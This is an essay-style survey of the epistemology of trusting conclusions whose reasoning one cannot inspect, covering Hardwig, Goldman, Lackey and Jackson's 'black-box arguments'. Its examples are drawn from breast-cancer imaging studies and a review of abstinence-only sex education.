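# Evaluating arguments that depend on reasoning one cannot inspect

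## Relying on reasoning one cannot see

People often accept a conclusion from a doctor, an intelligence officer with a secret informant, or a computer program that returns only an answer, without seeing the reasoning behind it. The philosopher John Hardwig opened *Epistemic dependence* (1985) with a list of things he believed without holding the evidence for them, including the diagnosis of his own irregular heartbeat. Philosophers treat such cases mostly as part of testimony, the study of how people can know things because others have said them. Mathematicians, judges and intelligence analysts meet the same problem in their work and have their own rules for it. In each field, somebody has to decide how much belief the conclusion deserves and what could substitute for inspecting the reasoning.

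A similar medical case shows how such an argument fits together. A woman finds a lump in her breast. She has a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) and an ultrasound, and a radiologist tells her that the images show no tumour. She has not seen the images and would not know what to look for in them. Her reasoning, written out, runs like this:

1. The images show no tumour. *(She has this on the radiologist's word.)*
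2. Images of this kind would very probably show a tumour if there were one.
3. So she very probably has no tumour.

She could look up premise 2, since researchers publish figures on how many cancers imaging misses. But in the consulting room, premise 1 is what the argumentation scholar Sally Jackson calls a "black-box argument", a part of an argument that supplies a conclusion but is not open to questioning within the discussion at hand. If a friend presses the woman on premise 1, she can only reply that the radiologist said so and that radiologists are usually right about such things.

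The philosopher Moti Mizrahi argues from empirical studies of expertise that an expert's saying something does not make it significantly more likely to be true. Seidel (2014), in *From Reasonably Scrutinizing Authorities To Scepticism*, replies in part that being an expert differs from being taken for one. This distinction helps defend the case for trusting experts, but it is less useful to a patient, who knows little about the doctor beyond a title.

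### Five ways reasoning can be out of reach

Why the reasoning is out of reach matters a good deal, because a remedy that works for one obstacle can be useless for another.

Sometimes the source withholds its reasoning. A lender may reject an application because of a credit score and refuse to say how it computes the score. *How the machine thinks*, an article on opacity in machine-learning algorithms that includes credit scoring among its cases, distinguishes deliberate secrecy by companies or states from opacity caused by the public's lack of technical knowledge or by the character and scale of the algorithms. The remedy for secrecy is disclosure. A court can order the lender to open its files, or the lender can show the formula to an inspector both sides trust.

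Disclosure would do little for the woman with the lump, because the reasoning is too technical for her. If the radiologist gave her the full report, she would read that the tissue is heterogeneously dense with no architectural distortion. A glossary would help her understand the terms, but as Goldman (2001) points out in *Experts*, a layperson can understand a statement and still be unable to judge whether it is true. For that, she needs years of training or, more realistically, a second radiologist.

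Reasoning can also be too long for one person to check. Suppose an accountant reports that a bank's ten million transactions for the year add up to the stated total. Each step is an addition that a schoolchild could do, so more training would not help. It does help to check a random sample, divide the work among many people, or run a second program that someone else wrote. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that matter to whether its result is right, and his definition covers computations of this sort.

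A source may also be unable to put the reasoning into words. Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the ‘gist’ of breast cancer*, showed 23 breast radiologists and physicians 200 mammograms for half a second each and asked them to score each image from 0 (confident that it is normal) to 100 (confident that it is abnormal). On a measure of how well each reader's scores separated cancers from normal images, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the median was about 0.81. It was still about 0.56 for older images that showed no visible sign of disease, from women who developed cancer only later. Brennan and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which radiologists could tell abnormal images from normal ones after a brief look, but did no better than chance when they had to mark the location of the abnormality on an outline of the breast.

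A radiologist in that position has a partly informative hunch but can't give reasons for it. Asking her again is unlikely to help, but testing her on images whose outcomes the tester already knows does. Such testing also shows how little one can rely on the hunch. Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) repeated the finding in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* and called the signal weak.

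Some knowledge can still pass from person to person without being put into words, though. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) describes a group at Moscow State University that set small sapphire crystals vibrating and timed how long the vibrations took to die away. For about twenty years, until the summer of 1999, nobody in the West could match the long times the group claimed. Collins partly attributes this failure to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that its owner has not put into words. Collins argues that such skill can spread through a scientific community by social contact even when no one can explain it. So scientists who cannot reproduce an experimental technique from a written account may be able to learn it through a long visit to the laboratory.

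Finally, there is reasoning that anyone could inspect but nobody has. Goldman imagines a person resting in a parked car with eyes closed while someone nearby calls out the make and colour of each passing car. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but then he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He could have found this out at any time by looking. A rumour works in much the same way when everyone who repeats it assumes that somebody else has checked it.

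In most real cases, the reasoning is hidden in more than one way. The formula behind a credit score can be secret and also too complicated for the applicant to follow even if it were disclosed. A radiologist's ordinary reading of a scan probably combines technical reasons she could state with impressions she could not.

### Reasons about the tumour and reasons about the radiologist

First-order reasons are facts and inferences that bear directly on whether a claim is true. For the claim that there is no tumour, they include the absence of a suspicious mass on the mammogram and how the lump feels. Reasons about the source are grounds for thinking that the source of a claim is likely to be right, such as the radiologist's training, her past results and how rushed she was that afternoon. The radiologist has plenty of first-order reasons, while the patient has nearly none. The patient can still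 have reasons about the source, but Goldman and Hardwig disagree over whether these keep her trust from being blind.

Reasons about the source bear on the tumour only through what the source has said. If the radiologist had gone home without reading the images, her twenty years of experience would give the patient no information about the lump.

The most useful reason of this sort is a source's reliability, meaning how often it is right about a given kind of question in given conditions. Brennan and colleagues cite studies in which screening mammography misses 5% to 30% of cancers, rising to as many as half depending on the type of lesion, the woman's age and the density of the breast. A single figure for the reliability of mammograms would therefore mislead a woman with very dense tissue. Individual readers also differ. In the half-second test, the weakest reader scored 0.65 on the images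 with cancer and the strongest 0.92, although all of them were professionally certified.

Calibration is the match between a source's stated confidence and how often it is right at that confidence. If a radiologist says "90% sure" on a hundred occasions and is right on about ninety of them, she is well calibrated at that level. A source can be reliable but poorly calibrated. The measure that Brennan and colleagues used is unaffected by whether a reader scores everything too high or too low, so a radiologist could rank the images perfectly even if all her stated probabilities were wrong. A patient who hears "I'm 99% sure" is relying on the radiologist's calibration as well as her skill at reading images.

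A track record is a source's past claims compared with what turned out to be true. A layperson can sometimes compile one without expertise, because some claims become easy to check with time. Goldman gives the example of an astronomer who predicts an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Hardly anyone can assess the prediction today, but anyone in the street there will be able to check it on the day. A missed tumour also usually becomes evident eventually, but each patient sees only her own case, so a hospital has to keep count of the misses for her.

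Sources are independent when their errors have no shared origin, and their agreement then adds evidence. If a second radiologist glances at the first one's report and signs below it, the patient still has only one opinion. Goldman's test is whether the second person would be more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. Philosophers still dispute the principle; Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, denies that it holds in general. Independence can fail even when two people are careful and never speak to each other. If a tumour left no trace on the mammogram, every radiologist who reads it will miss the tumour, and only a different kind of test has much chance of catching the mistake.

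A defeater, such as the blindfold, is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* distinguishes doubts that a hearer has from doubts that the hearer ought to have, and counts both as defeaters. If the report the woman is holding has another patient's name at the top, her belief loses some or all of its justification, even if she hasn't noticed the name.

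Deference is adopting a source's view because it is that source's view. A patient who takes a radiologist's word about a lump is deferring, unlike a student who follows a proof and comes to agree with the teacher. Philosophers disagree about how completely the patient should defer. Suppose she is convinced that the lump has grown since the spring. On one view, called preemption, the radiologist's judgement replaces her own reasons, so her impression of the lump no longer counts. On the rival view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, the radiologist's word is a very strong reason that she should add to her others, so her impression still counts for something.

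### Believing, how strongly, and acting

The woman has to decide whether to believe that she has no tumour, how strongly to believe it, and whether to leave the lump alone. These are separate decisions, though they are easy to confuse. She can trust the radiologist firmly and still have good reason not to leave the lump alone.

How strongly to believe a conclusion whose reasoning one cannot see depends on how likely it was beforehand, as well as on its source. *Sensitivity, specificity and predictive values of breast imaging* reports that when imaging pointed to cancer, the patient had it in 76% of cases if a specialist had referred her and in 60% otherwise, because cancer was more common among the patients whom specialists referred. The figures are old and today's would differ, but the same reasoning applies to an all-clear. A high-risk patient should be less sure than a low-risk one that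 she is free of cancer, even if the same radiologist tells them both the same thing.

A study from Beaumont Hospital in Dublin gives the clearest example of the separation between believing and acting. Alameer, Common and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically guided core biopsy and cutaneous punch biopsy*, reviewed 283 biopsies from patients whose breasts had seemed suspicious on physical examination but whose mammogram and ultrasound were normal. Eighteen of the biopsies, about 6%, found a malignancy. A patient in that group who believed that she had no cancer would therefore have had about a 94% chance of being right, yet the national guideline they cite recommends a biopsy for suspicious lumps with normal imaging. A doctor can follow it without distrusting the radiologist. In those 18 cases the radiologist may have described the images correctly, but premise 2, that the images would have shown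 a tumour, was false.

Six per cent is probably too high for a woman with an ordinary lump. Most of the malignancies were in patients with changes to the nipple, and of the 166 biopsies in which the doctor took a core of tissue with a needle, only two found cancer, which is 1.2%. Whether that is enough to justify a biopsy depends on the costs. Suppose for simplicity that a biopsy always finds a cancer that is there. Then the biopsy is worth having when

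*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability of cancer after normal imaging, *L* is the harm of leaving a cancer undiscovered, and *C* is the harm of the biopsy. At 18 in 283, a missed cancer has to be about 16 times as bad as a biopsy to justify one. At 2 in 166 it has to be 83 times as bad.

Sixteen is easy to accept. Eighty-three may well be right too, but at that number the risks of the procedure start to matter. *Triple assessment breast clinics* lists the rare complications of a needle biopsy, including infection and a collapsed lung, and reports that such biopsies added no diagnostic value for less suspicious lumps with normal imaging. These risks have to be weighed against *L*, the harm of a false all-clear. *Delayed breast cancer diagnosis after repeated recall at biennial screening mammography*, a Dutch follow-up study, describes one group of 32 women whose cancer was confirmed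 only after a second recall. Ten of them had gone home after the first recall with a classification of normal or benign and no biopsy. Those ten cases illustrate *L*, but they can't be used to estimate how often an all-clear is wrong, because the group contains only women whose diagnosis was delayed.

People can also act on a claim without quite believing it. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on testimony describes a driver in a hurry who gets complicated directions from a stranger. The driver may follow them while reserving judgement, because there is no time for anything better. An observer who saw only the driving could not tell this from full belief, which is a problem for any experiment that infers trust from behaviour.

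Evaluating reasoning one cannot see requires several kinds of evidence. Whether reasons to trust a source can justify a belief at all is a philosophical question that surveys cannot settle. Probability models show how much an unexplained report should change someone's initial odds if the source's reliability is known. Measuring that reliability requires testing the source on questions whose answers the tester already knows, and the results may not carry over to other kinds of questions. Some experiments show what people respond to when they cannot check a source. Others test whether the reasons a source gives are the ones that produced its answer.

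Institutions have had to make real decisions using substitutes for inspecting the reasoning. Mathematicians sometimes get a certificate along with a result, which lets others check the result without following how anyone found it. Courts and intelligence agencies rarely have such a reliable check. They must often decide by a fixed date on the word of a witness or an informant, and they may never learn whether it was true. The continued use of one of their rules is therefore only weak evidence that the rule picks out reliable sources.

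## Whether trust in a source can justify belief

Philosophers disagree about whether reasons to trust someone, such as the patient's reasons to trust her radiologist, can justify a belief. Goldman finds the problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. Much of the recent debate responds to Hardwig, who thinks trust can justify a belief even when the believer could never follow the expert's reasoning.

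### Hardwig's case for deferring

In *Epistemic dependence*, Hardwig imagines two people, A and B, and a claim *p*. A has done the research and has good reasons to believe *p*. B has done no research, but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe *p*. Hardwig holds that B then also has good reasons to believe *p*. B only needs grounds for thinking that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, and the patient has such grounds if she knows that a trained radiologist looked at her images.

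Hardwig then makes B about as ignorant as a person can be. His B:

1. has not carried out the inquiry that would supply the evidence for *p*;
2. is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps never could be;
3. cannot judge the merits of the evidence that A found;
4. may not even understand that evidence or how it supports *p*.

Hardwig cannot check the reasoning behind relativity himself, since he could not get through first-year calculus. He argues that believing it on the word of experts can still be rational, because the alternative is absurd. People in any complex society believe many things because of research they haven't done. If all those beliefs were irrational, a society's members would become less rational as it found out more.

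This argument makes it hard to deny that B is rational, but it doesn't explain how B can tell a good source from a bad one. An astrologer may also have studied for decades. Hardwig answers that long inquiry makes someone less likely to be wrong where inquiry is an effective way to settle the question, but a layperson may not know whether inquiry is effective in astrology.

Hardwig also argues that it can be rational not to think for oneself. If the patient wants to stop depending on her radiologist, she can ask other doctors how good the radiologist is, but then she depends on them. Studying her own images would replace a trained judgement with a crude one. She may raise objections, and the radiologist may even accept one, but only people with the radiologist's training can judge whether an objection is good. The patient may have to accept that hers fails even though it still seems good to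 her. Hardwig says that even when her doctors disagree, a patient should not read up on the problem and then make her own diagnosis.

Hardwig allows that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who has a financial interest in the answer, is lying, or is covering for colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to other experts, who can test the argument itself. If the best experts disagree, the layperson has to suspend belief or choose on a basis that Hardwig admits is not rational.

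Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. They divided into five groups to search an enormous number of photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of them would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in the paper. So either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows the result. Hardwig leaves the choice to the reader. In *The Role of Trust in Knowledge* (1991), he wrote that such trust must be at least partly blind, though Goldman notes that Hardwig soon calls it blind without that qualification.

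Someone who accepts all this for patients might still want specialists to defer less readily. In *The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy*, Dellsén holds that experts should ideally think for themselves. If radiologists deferred to one another too readily, a patient's second opinion would no longer be independent of the first.

### Whether an expert's word is evidence

Hardwig also claims that B's reasons are not evidence for *p*, which his critics have found hard to accept. By evidence he means anything that counts towards establishing that *p* is true. He argues that the case for *p* is no stronger after B hears about A's research than it was before, and that a chain of people citing one another is worthless unless it ends with somebody who holds the evidence. He also argues that if another expert has evidence against *p*, only A's evidence counts against that expert's evidence, and B's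 confidence in A adds nothing.

Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, calls this the "no-evidence thesis" and finds the arguments for it inconclusive at best. In his view, B's good reason to believe that A has good reason to believe *p* is itself evidence for *p*, at least for B. He also thinks the thesis fits badly with Hardwig's claims about how experts rely on each other. Moretti explains the difficulty in *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*. Suppose the radiologist accepted a claim about X-rays on a physicist's word. If testimony is never evidence, she has no evidence for the claim, and a patient who hears it from her and concludes that she must have evidence is mistaken. Hardwig's formula would therefore fail in a great many cases, since he insists that experts constantly accept claims from other experts.

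Moretti also has a direct argument from probability. Let E be the statement that an expert has asserted *p*, and K the statement that she has good evidence for *p*. On the usual probabilistic account, E is evidence for *p* if learning E makes *p* more probable, that is, if Pr(*p* | E) > Pr(*p*). A theorem proved by the philosophers Tomoji Shogenji and William Roche guarantees this under three conditions:

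- E makes K more probable.
- K makes *p* more probable.
- E does not make *p* less probable for someone who already knows whether K is true.

Ordinary cases of expert testimony seem to meet all three. Suppose a layperson thinks there is a 20% chance that the expert has good evidence for *p*. She gives *p* a probability of 95% if the expert has such evidence and 40% if not. Her initial probability for *p* is therefore 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 51%. The expert then asserts *p*, and the layperson becomes 90% sure that the expert has good evidence. Her probability for *p* rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4, or about 90%. Moretti applies the argument only to mathematics and natural science, because elsewhere an expert's statement can affect its own truth. If a leading economist predicts a fall in share prices, investors may sell and cause the fall.

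Hardwig could answer that he means evidence for the community as a whole. Patients who trust the radiologist's conclusion add nothing to the evidence her images provide for it. Moretti grants that the thesis is true on this reading, but thinks that it loses most of its interest and that the problem of experts relying on other experts remains. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, similarly distinguishes between asking what *the* evidence is that smoking causes lung cancer and asking what *my* evidence is. "Experts say so" is a poor answer to the first question but a reasonable answer to the second.

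So the critics are right about the patient, since the radiologist's word should change how probable she thinks a tumour is. Conceding this does little damage to Hardwig's larger argument. He says in a footnote that most of it needs only the weaker claim that B's reasons depend on A's.

### Trust by default

Hardwig requires B to have good reasons to believe that A is well informed. Some philosophers require less. Tyler Burge's Acceptance Principle (1993) entitles people to accept whatever someone presents to them as true, if they understand it and have no stronger reasons against it. For Burge, this entitlement does not depend on experience of how often people tell the truth. Richard Foley (1994) likewise holds that it is reasonable to let other people's opinions influence one's own without special information that those people are reliable. Elizabeth Fricker and others disagree. They hold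 that a hearer needs positive grounds for accepting what a speaker says, such as evidence that the speaker is competent and sincere.

Burge and Foley have good reason to ask so little. Nobody has personally checked enough testimony to infer from those checks alone that testimony is generally reliable, and a child has checked hardly any. Goldman is not sure that such an inference is as hopeless as it looks. A small child hears people talk mostly about things in plain view, like a cat or a toy under the piano, and can see that the speaker is looking at them too. That may be enough for the child to learn that people usually talk about what they are in a position to know. Goldman doesn't press the suggestion, partly because babies, in order to learn what words mean, may have to assume that speakers are talking about what they can see.

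The disagreement matters most when a hearer knows nothing about a speaker. In Goldman's example, a passer-by states a sophisticated mathematical theorem. On Burge's view, the hearer has some entitlement to believe it straight away, while Fricker's side would want to know more about the passer-by. But both sides will say that the hearer has better grounds if the passer-by turns out to be a mathematics professor she knows, and worse grounds if he is nine years old.

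A patient usually knows something about her radiologist, such as that the radiologist works in a hospital and that somebody must have certified her. Most of this also comes from other people's testimony, as Hardwig would point out. Ward replies that people who depend on testimony in general can still scrutinise a particular piece of it and ask how well it fits with their other beliefs. He adds that if laypeople can check experts only by asking other experts, this is as much a reason to doubt experts as to trust them. In some branches of forensic science, for example, practitioners have vouched for one another although nobody had rigorously tested the field's main assumptions.

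A default rule of trusting what experts say doesn't help when two of them contradict each other, because the hearer would start out entitled to believe each one but can't believe both.

### Choosing between two experts

Goldman's reply to Hardwig concerns this last situation. He agrees that a novice usually lacks the expert's reasons, but he thinks she may have other reasons to judge one expert better placed than a rival, in which case her trust is not blind.

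Goldman starts by dividing an expert's statements into esoteric ones, whose truth a novice cannot judge for herself, and exoteric ones, which she can check. If two surgeons are arguing about an operation, the patient can check a claim about what one of them told her in March, but she can't judge a claim about how some tissue will heal. Most of the important premises in an expert's argument are likely to be esoteric, so the patient will rarely have what Goldman calls direct justification, where she accepts the conclusion because she can see that the premises are true and support it. She may still have indirect justification, where she infers from how the surgeons argue that one of them knows more and is therefore more likely to be right.

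Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, beginning with the experts' performance in argument. If one surgeon answers every point the other raises, and the other answers none, the patient has some reason to prefer the first, even if she can't tell whether the answers are correct. Speed and fluency are weaker signs. Goldman warns that practised debaters and well-coached witnesses can seem better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this weakness is fatal in public disputes, because a well-prepared industry spokesman will beat a climate scientist in debate unless the scientist is also a skilled debater.

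The novice can also ask how many other experts agree with each side. Their agreement means little if they did not form their views independently, as when followers repeat what their guru says. Goldman would not advise a novice to believe creationists even if they came to outnumber evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more on their leaders than biologists do. But Levy points out that good scientists also routinely depend on each other. A biologist accepts much of evolutionary theory on trust, and co-authors often can't repeat each other's work. One has to know a field to judge how much of this dependence is healthy in it.

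Other experts may also have assessed the two rivals, informally or by awarding them degrees and licences. Goldman regards a credential as a form of agreement, since examiners pass candidates who have mastered the methods and facts that the examiners accept. A diploma is therefore worth little if the field is unsound. In lasting disputes, both sides also tend to include people with excellent credentials. Levy's example is Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, who allied himself with campaigns to cast doubt on well-supported science.

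Evidence about interests and biases is often easier to find. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The gap is a reason for caution, though it does not prove that the companies' reports were wrong, because a company may choose to fund studies of its more promising drugs. Such evidence also doesn't help when both experts have something to gain, or when the whole field shares a bias. Levy adds that many climate scientists need grants to pay their salaries, so their opponents can accuse them of having financial motives too. He thinks the accusation is unfair, but that a novice would struggle to show this.

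Goldman suggests that track records may be the novice's best evidence. Novices can use them because some claims that only experts can assess now can be checked by anyone later, such as a prediction of an eclipse over Santa Fe. Similarly, a novice who doesn't know how to repair an air conditioner can see whether it works after the repair. Repeated success is unlikely to be luck when there were thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that helps. Once novices have identified a few experts, they can give some credit to people whom those experts train or recommend.

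But track records are often unavailable, for example to a juror who hears two rival witnesses. They can also mislead. Levy notes that if new brake pads work well, this shows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, not that the car needed them. Researchers still disagree about whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered death rates, so a novice has little hope of judging how accurate economists' predictions about it were.

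### Levy's case for giving up the problem

Levy's more general complaint is that these five kinds of evidence only extend trust that people already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people they give degrees to, but people who trust other institutions will also check credentials and end up trusting different experts. In Levy's view, climate sceptics typically do check, but they start from unreliable sources and extend their trust from there, much as everyone else does from better ones.

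Levy compares novices who try to do more than this with "epistemic trespassers", experts who pass judgement on questions in somebody else's field. A virologist's opinion on whether a lockdown does more good than harm is not worth much, because the question requires skills that virologists don't learn. Even a virologist's judgement about whether a scientific consensus formed in the right way would be suspect, and a novice has fewer of the relevant skills. Levy would rather change what novices see, by getting reliable news sources to more people and making experts easier to tell from charlatans. He compares this to the trade associations and stock exchanges that helped buyers and sellers deal with strangers when personal reputation was no longer enough.

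Levy shows that the five kinds of evidence are weak in long-running public disputes. But he grants that people sometimes use them to filter out unreliable sources, and that disputes tend not to last when the records are plain. His examples are therefore the disputes that remained after the easier ones had ended. A defender of Goldman could say that the evidence worked in the easy cases, and that a patient choosing a surgeon may well face one of them. Levy's description also fits track records less well than it fits credentials. Somebody who watches a machine start working again learns something about the mechanic without trusting any institution. Goldman never claimed to have a method for every case, and he calls his own conclusions "decidedly mixed".

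### Letting a source's judgement replace one's own

Someone who has found a source that deserves trust still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. On one view, called preemption, the source's judgement replaces her own reasons. She still knows what those reasons are, but she no longer relies on them. The view comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, and Linda Zagzebski extended it from political authority to belief. Lackey, in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, repeats Zagzebski's comparison with a driver at a red light, who knows that she is in a hurry but, if she accepts the law's authority, doesn't count this as a reason to drive on.

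Raz's main argument is about how often people end up being right. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions of some kind a source is right 90% of the time and you are right 60% of the time, and that your errors are independent of the source's. Out of 100 questions, one should expect:

| | You are right | You are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **The source is right** | 54 | 36 |
| **The source is wrong** | 6 | 4 |

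You and the source disagree on 42 questions, and the source is right on 36 of them (about 86%). If you always adopt its answer, you will be right 90 times. If you give the source extra weight but still keep your own answer in a third of the disagreements, chosen more or less at random, you will be right 80 times. These figures assume that your errors and the source's are independent, but even without that assumption, these two success rates mean that the source must be right in at least 80% of the disagreements.

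Zagzebski also compares how people and rats predict the colour of a light that flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise. People tend to say green about 75% of the time. If their guesses bear no relation to the actual flashes, they will be right 62.5% of the time. Rats choose green every time and are right 75% of the time.

Lackey accepts, for the sake of argument, that one should always follow the better source, but replies that this doesn't require preemption. A person could weigh the source's view against her own, find the source's far weightier, and side with it in all 42 disagreements, and she too would be right 90 times.

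Weighing your own opinion along with the source's also makes your confidence more accurate, an advantage that a count of right answers doesn't measure. When you and the source agree, the shared answer is right 54 times out of 58, or 93%. When you disagree, the source is right 86% of the time. If you set your own opinion aside completely, you will be 90% confident in both cases, which is slightly too cautious when you agree and slightly too confident when you disagree. Ward makes the related objection that Zagzebski ignores degrees of belief. An expert can be much more likely than you to be right, yet not reliable enough to believe. If a specialist can identify the cause of a rare rash three times in ten, and a patient would guess it once in a hundred, the specialist's answer is far better than the patient's but still probably wrong.

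Lackey further argues that some rules would do better than always deferring, such as deferring unless one is certain that the authority is wrong. Suppose that you feel certain in five of the table's 42 disagreements, and that you are right in four of those five. If you overrule the source in those five cases and defer in the rest, you will be right 93 times instead of 90. Overruling the source improves your results only if you are right in more than half of the cases where you do it. You are right in only one in seven of all the disagreements, so you have to be right much more often when you feel certain.

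Feeling certain that a more reliable source is wrong is often not a good reason to overrule it. One of Lackey's examples supports her opponents on this point. In it, someone knows that she is bad at noticing sexism and has a colleague who is good at it. If she overrules the colleague whenever she feels sure that a remark was harmless, she is relying on the same faulty judgement that gave her a reason to defer. A patient who is certain that the radiologist has someone else's scans is in a different position, because the patient can read the name on a scan without knowing any radiology.

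### Outrageous claims

Lackey's best-known type of counterexample involves an authority who says something outrageous. Suppose a churchgoer regards her pastor as an authority on morality, and he tells her that women are morally inferior to men. If his word replaces all her other reasons, it seems she may rationally believe him, despite everything she knows about women and men. Lackey also asks how the claim could even strike her as outrageous, since it sounds absurd only in light of her other evidence, which preemption excludes.

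Zagzebski had already offered a reply in 2012. An outrageous statement can defeat your belief that the speaker is an authority. If a doctor tells you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you will put more trust in your belief that nobody should do this than in your belief that the doctor is a good guide to your health. You then stop treating the doctor as an authority, so the doctor's statement no longer preempts your own view. Preemption holds as long as you judge the doctor to be a better guide than you are.

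Lackey finds this reply inadequate because many people keep regarding their leaders as authorities even when those leaders tell them that one race is inferior to another. Zagzebski would have to say that these people can rationally believe it. Lackey also thinks that the reply gives up the main idea. People have to compare a statement with what they already believe to notice that it is too strange to come from a genuine authority, and this is what people who weigh evidence do. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the advice to follow an authority every time.

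A preemptionist might say that we should use our own evidence to decide who is an authority, but not to decide what to believe about the authority's subject. The pills example shows why this is difficult, since the patient's evidence against the doctor's competence is her opinion about the pills. A preemptionist could still defend a weaker rule, on which one defers by default and reopens the question only when something looks glaringly wrong. That rule may suit someone who judges ordinary cases poorly but extreme ones well. It is hard to distinguish from Lackey's suggestion that one defer unless the authority's claim is highly doubtful.

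### Experts as advisers

Lackey proposes that people treat experts as advisers, whose word is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. She points to trials, where both sides may call experts and the jurors must reach a verdict on all the evidence. A good adviser also answers questions and helps the other person understand. Lackey describes an oncologist, Matilda, who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer solely because a competent colleague told her so in a brief conversation. Matilda may well know this, but she has not seen the test results and couldn't answer the patient's questions. Lackey thinks an expert who asserts a diagnosis ought to be able to answer them.

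Hardwig's layperson seems to be a problem for this view, because someone who knows nothing about gunshot residue has nothing to weigh against a forensic scientist's opinion. Lackey answers that such a person may still have plenty of evidence that the scientist is reliable, and that weighing this evidence can lead to almost complete deference. She and Hardwig would often give this person the same practical advice.

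She also claims that her model makes it easier to choose between experts who disagree. Even a novice who can't tell which of them is right can tell which one explains the issues more clearly or listens better. This may help the novice find a good adviser, but these qualities are evidence of being right only if experts who have them are right more often. Goldman's warning about fluent speakers applies here too. Weighing evidence would also not obviously help members of the insular groups that Lackey worries about, since almost all their evidence may come from the group.

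The advantages Lackey lists also depend on the listener being able to question the adviser. A secret informant whom the listener never meets, or a program that returns only an answer, offers no explanations to assess. On Lackey's model, the listener should still weigh the answer, but she has only her own background beliefs and whatever she can find out about how often the source is right.

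## Arguments with premises closed to questioning

Legislators who rely on a scientific study often can't question anyone who worked on it, whereas a patient can usually ask her doctor a few questions. Many legislators couldn't follow the answers even if they could ask. Sally Jackson introduced the term "black-box argument" in 2008 to describe how the results of such studies enter public policy debates.

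### Closed within one discussion

Jackson borrowed the black box metaphor from Bruno Latour, who studied how scientists work. In *Science in Action* (1987), Latour describes how a disputed hypothesis becomes an accepted result. While biologists were arguing about the structure of DNA, a rival could attack the measurements or propose another shape. Once they had agreed on the double helix, other researchers could build on it without repeating the old arguments. Latour calls such a result a black box because people put questions in and take answers out without looking at the workings.

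In conversation, someone who doubts a claim can ask for a reason, and then a reason for that reason. With a black-box argument, the participants can only accept the method's result or reject the method outright. The same result may be open to questioning in another setting. A committee that must settle a budget by Friday may have to take or leave a statistical finding without examining the steps behind it, while statisticians at a conference the following week argue over every step.

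Jackson sees such an argument partly as an appeal to authority like any other. Whatever helps a novice choose between experts, such as Goldman's five kinds of evidence, should therefore help here too, and a reader who takes this view will ask who the researchers are and who paid them. Jackson also sees the argument as an invention like those of engineers, a technique that people have built for reaching conclusions that others will accept. Readers can then ask which mistakes the method prevents, and find out without knowing anything about the researchers.

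The journal published a comment on Jackson's article. Its author found the idea valuable but asked how a scientific black box differs from a passage of the Bible or the Koran, which some people also treat as beyond question. If everyone in a discussion agrees to trust a source, they can reasonably proceed on that basis, but the source may still be wrong. The author also worried that advocates could exploit the lack of clear criteria, for example by presenting a result as settled when people should still doubt it.

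Jackson's comparison with engineering suggests part of an answer. Researchers can redesign a method when a critic finds a case where it fails, whereas believers don't normally revise a verse for that reason. But being able to redesign a method only helps if somebody is looking for its failures.

### A review enters a policy debate

Jackson's example is a dispute over sex education under President George W. Bush. The Bush administration wanted to spend federal money on programmes that promoted sexual abstinence, while health researchers wanted it spent on programmes that improved public health. *Sexual abstinence only programmes to prevent HIV infection in high income countries* (Underhill, Montgomery and Operario, 2007) is a systematic review of programmes that encourage abstinence without promoting condoms. In a systematic review, researchers try to find and assess all the relevant studies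 by explicit rules.

They published another version through Cochrane, an international organisation that produces such reviews. For *Abstinence-only programs for preventing HIV infection in high-income countries*, three reviewers went through 20,070 records and 326 full papers and included 13 trials with 15,940 participants, all young people in the United States. Overall, the programmes did not affect whether participants had unprotected sex, how many partners they had or whether they started having sex.

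An opponent of the funding might argue:

1. Abstinence-only programmes do not reduce young people's risk of HIV. *(She has this from the review.)*
2. The government should pay only for sex education that improves health.
3. So the government should stop paying for abstinence-only programmes.

A senator who knows nothing about clinical trials can still reject premise 2. Jackson herself notes that the core disagreement was about how to use federal money. The commentator goes further and doubts that scientific evidence played the leading role in the dispute, since the administration argued from the value of chastity and monogamy and the researchers argued from consequences. If that is right, even a perfect review could not have settled the dispute.

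The senator can also ask whether premise 1 reports the review correctly. According to NEJM Clinician, none of the trials measured how many participants caught HIV. The researchers inferred the risk from what participants reported about their behaviour, infections and pregnancies. An opponent who claimed that the programmes spread disease would have even weaker evidence. In one trial, participants reported more sexually transmitted infections and pregnancies than the comparison group, but many people had dropped out of that trial, and other trials found no significant effect.

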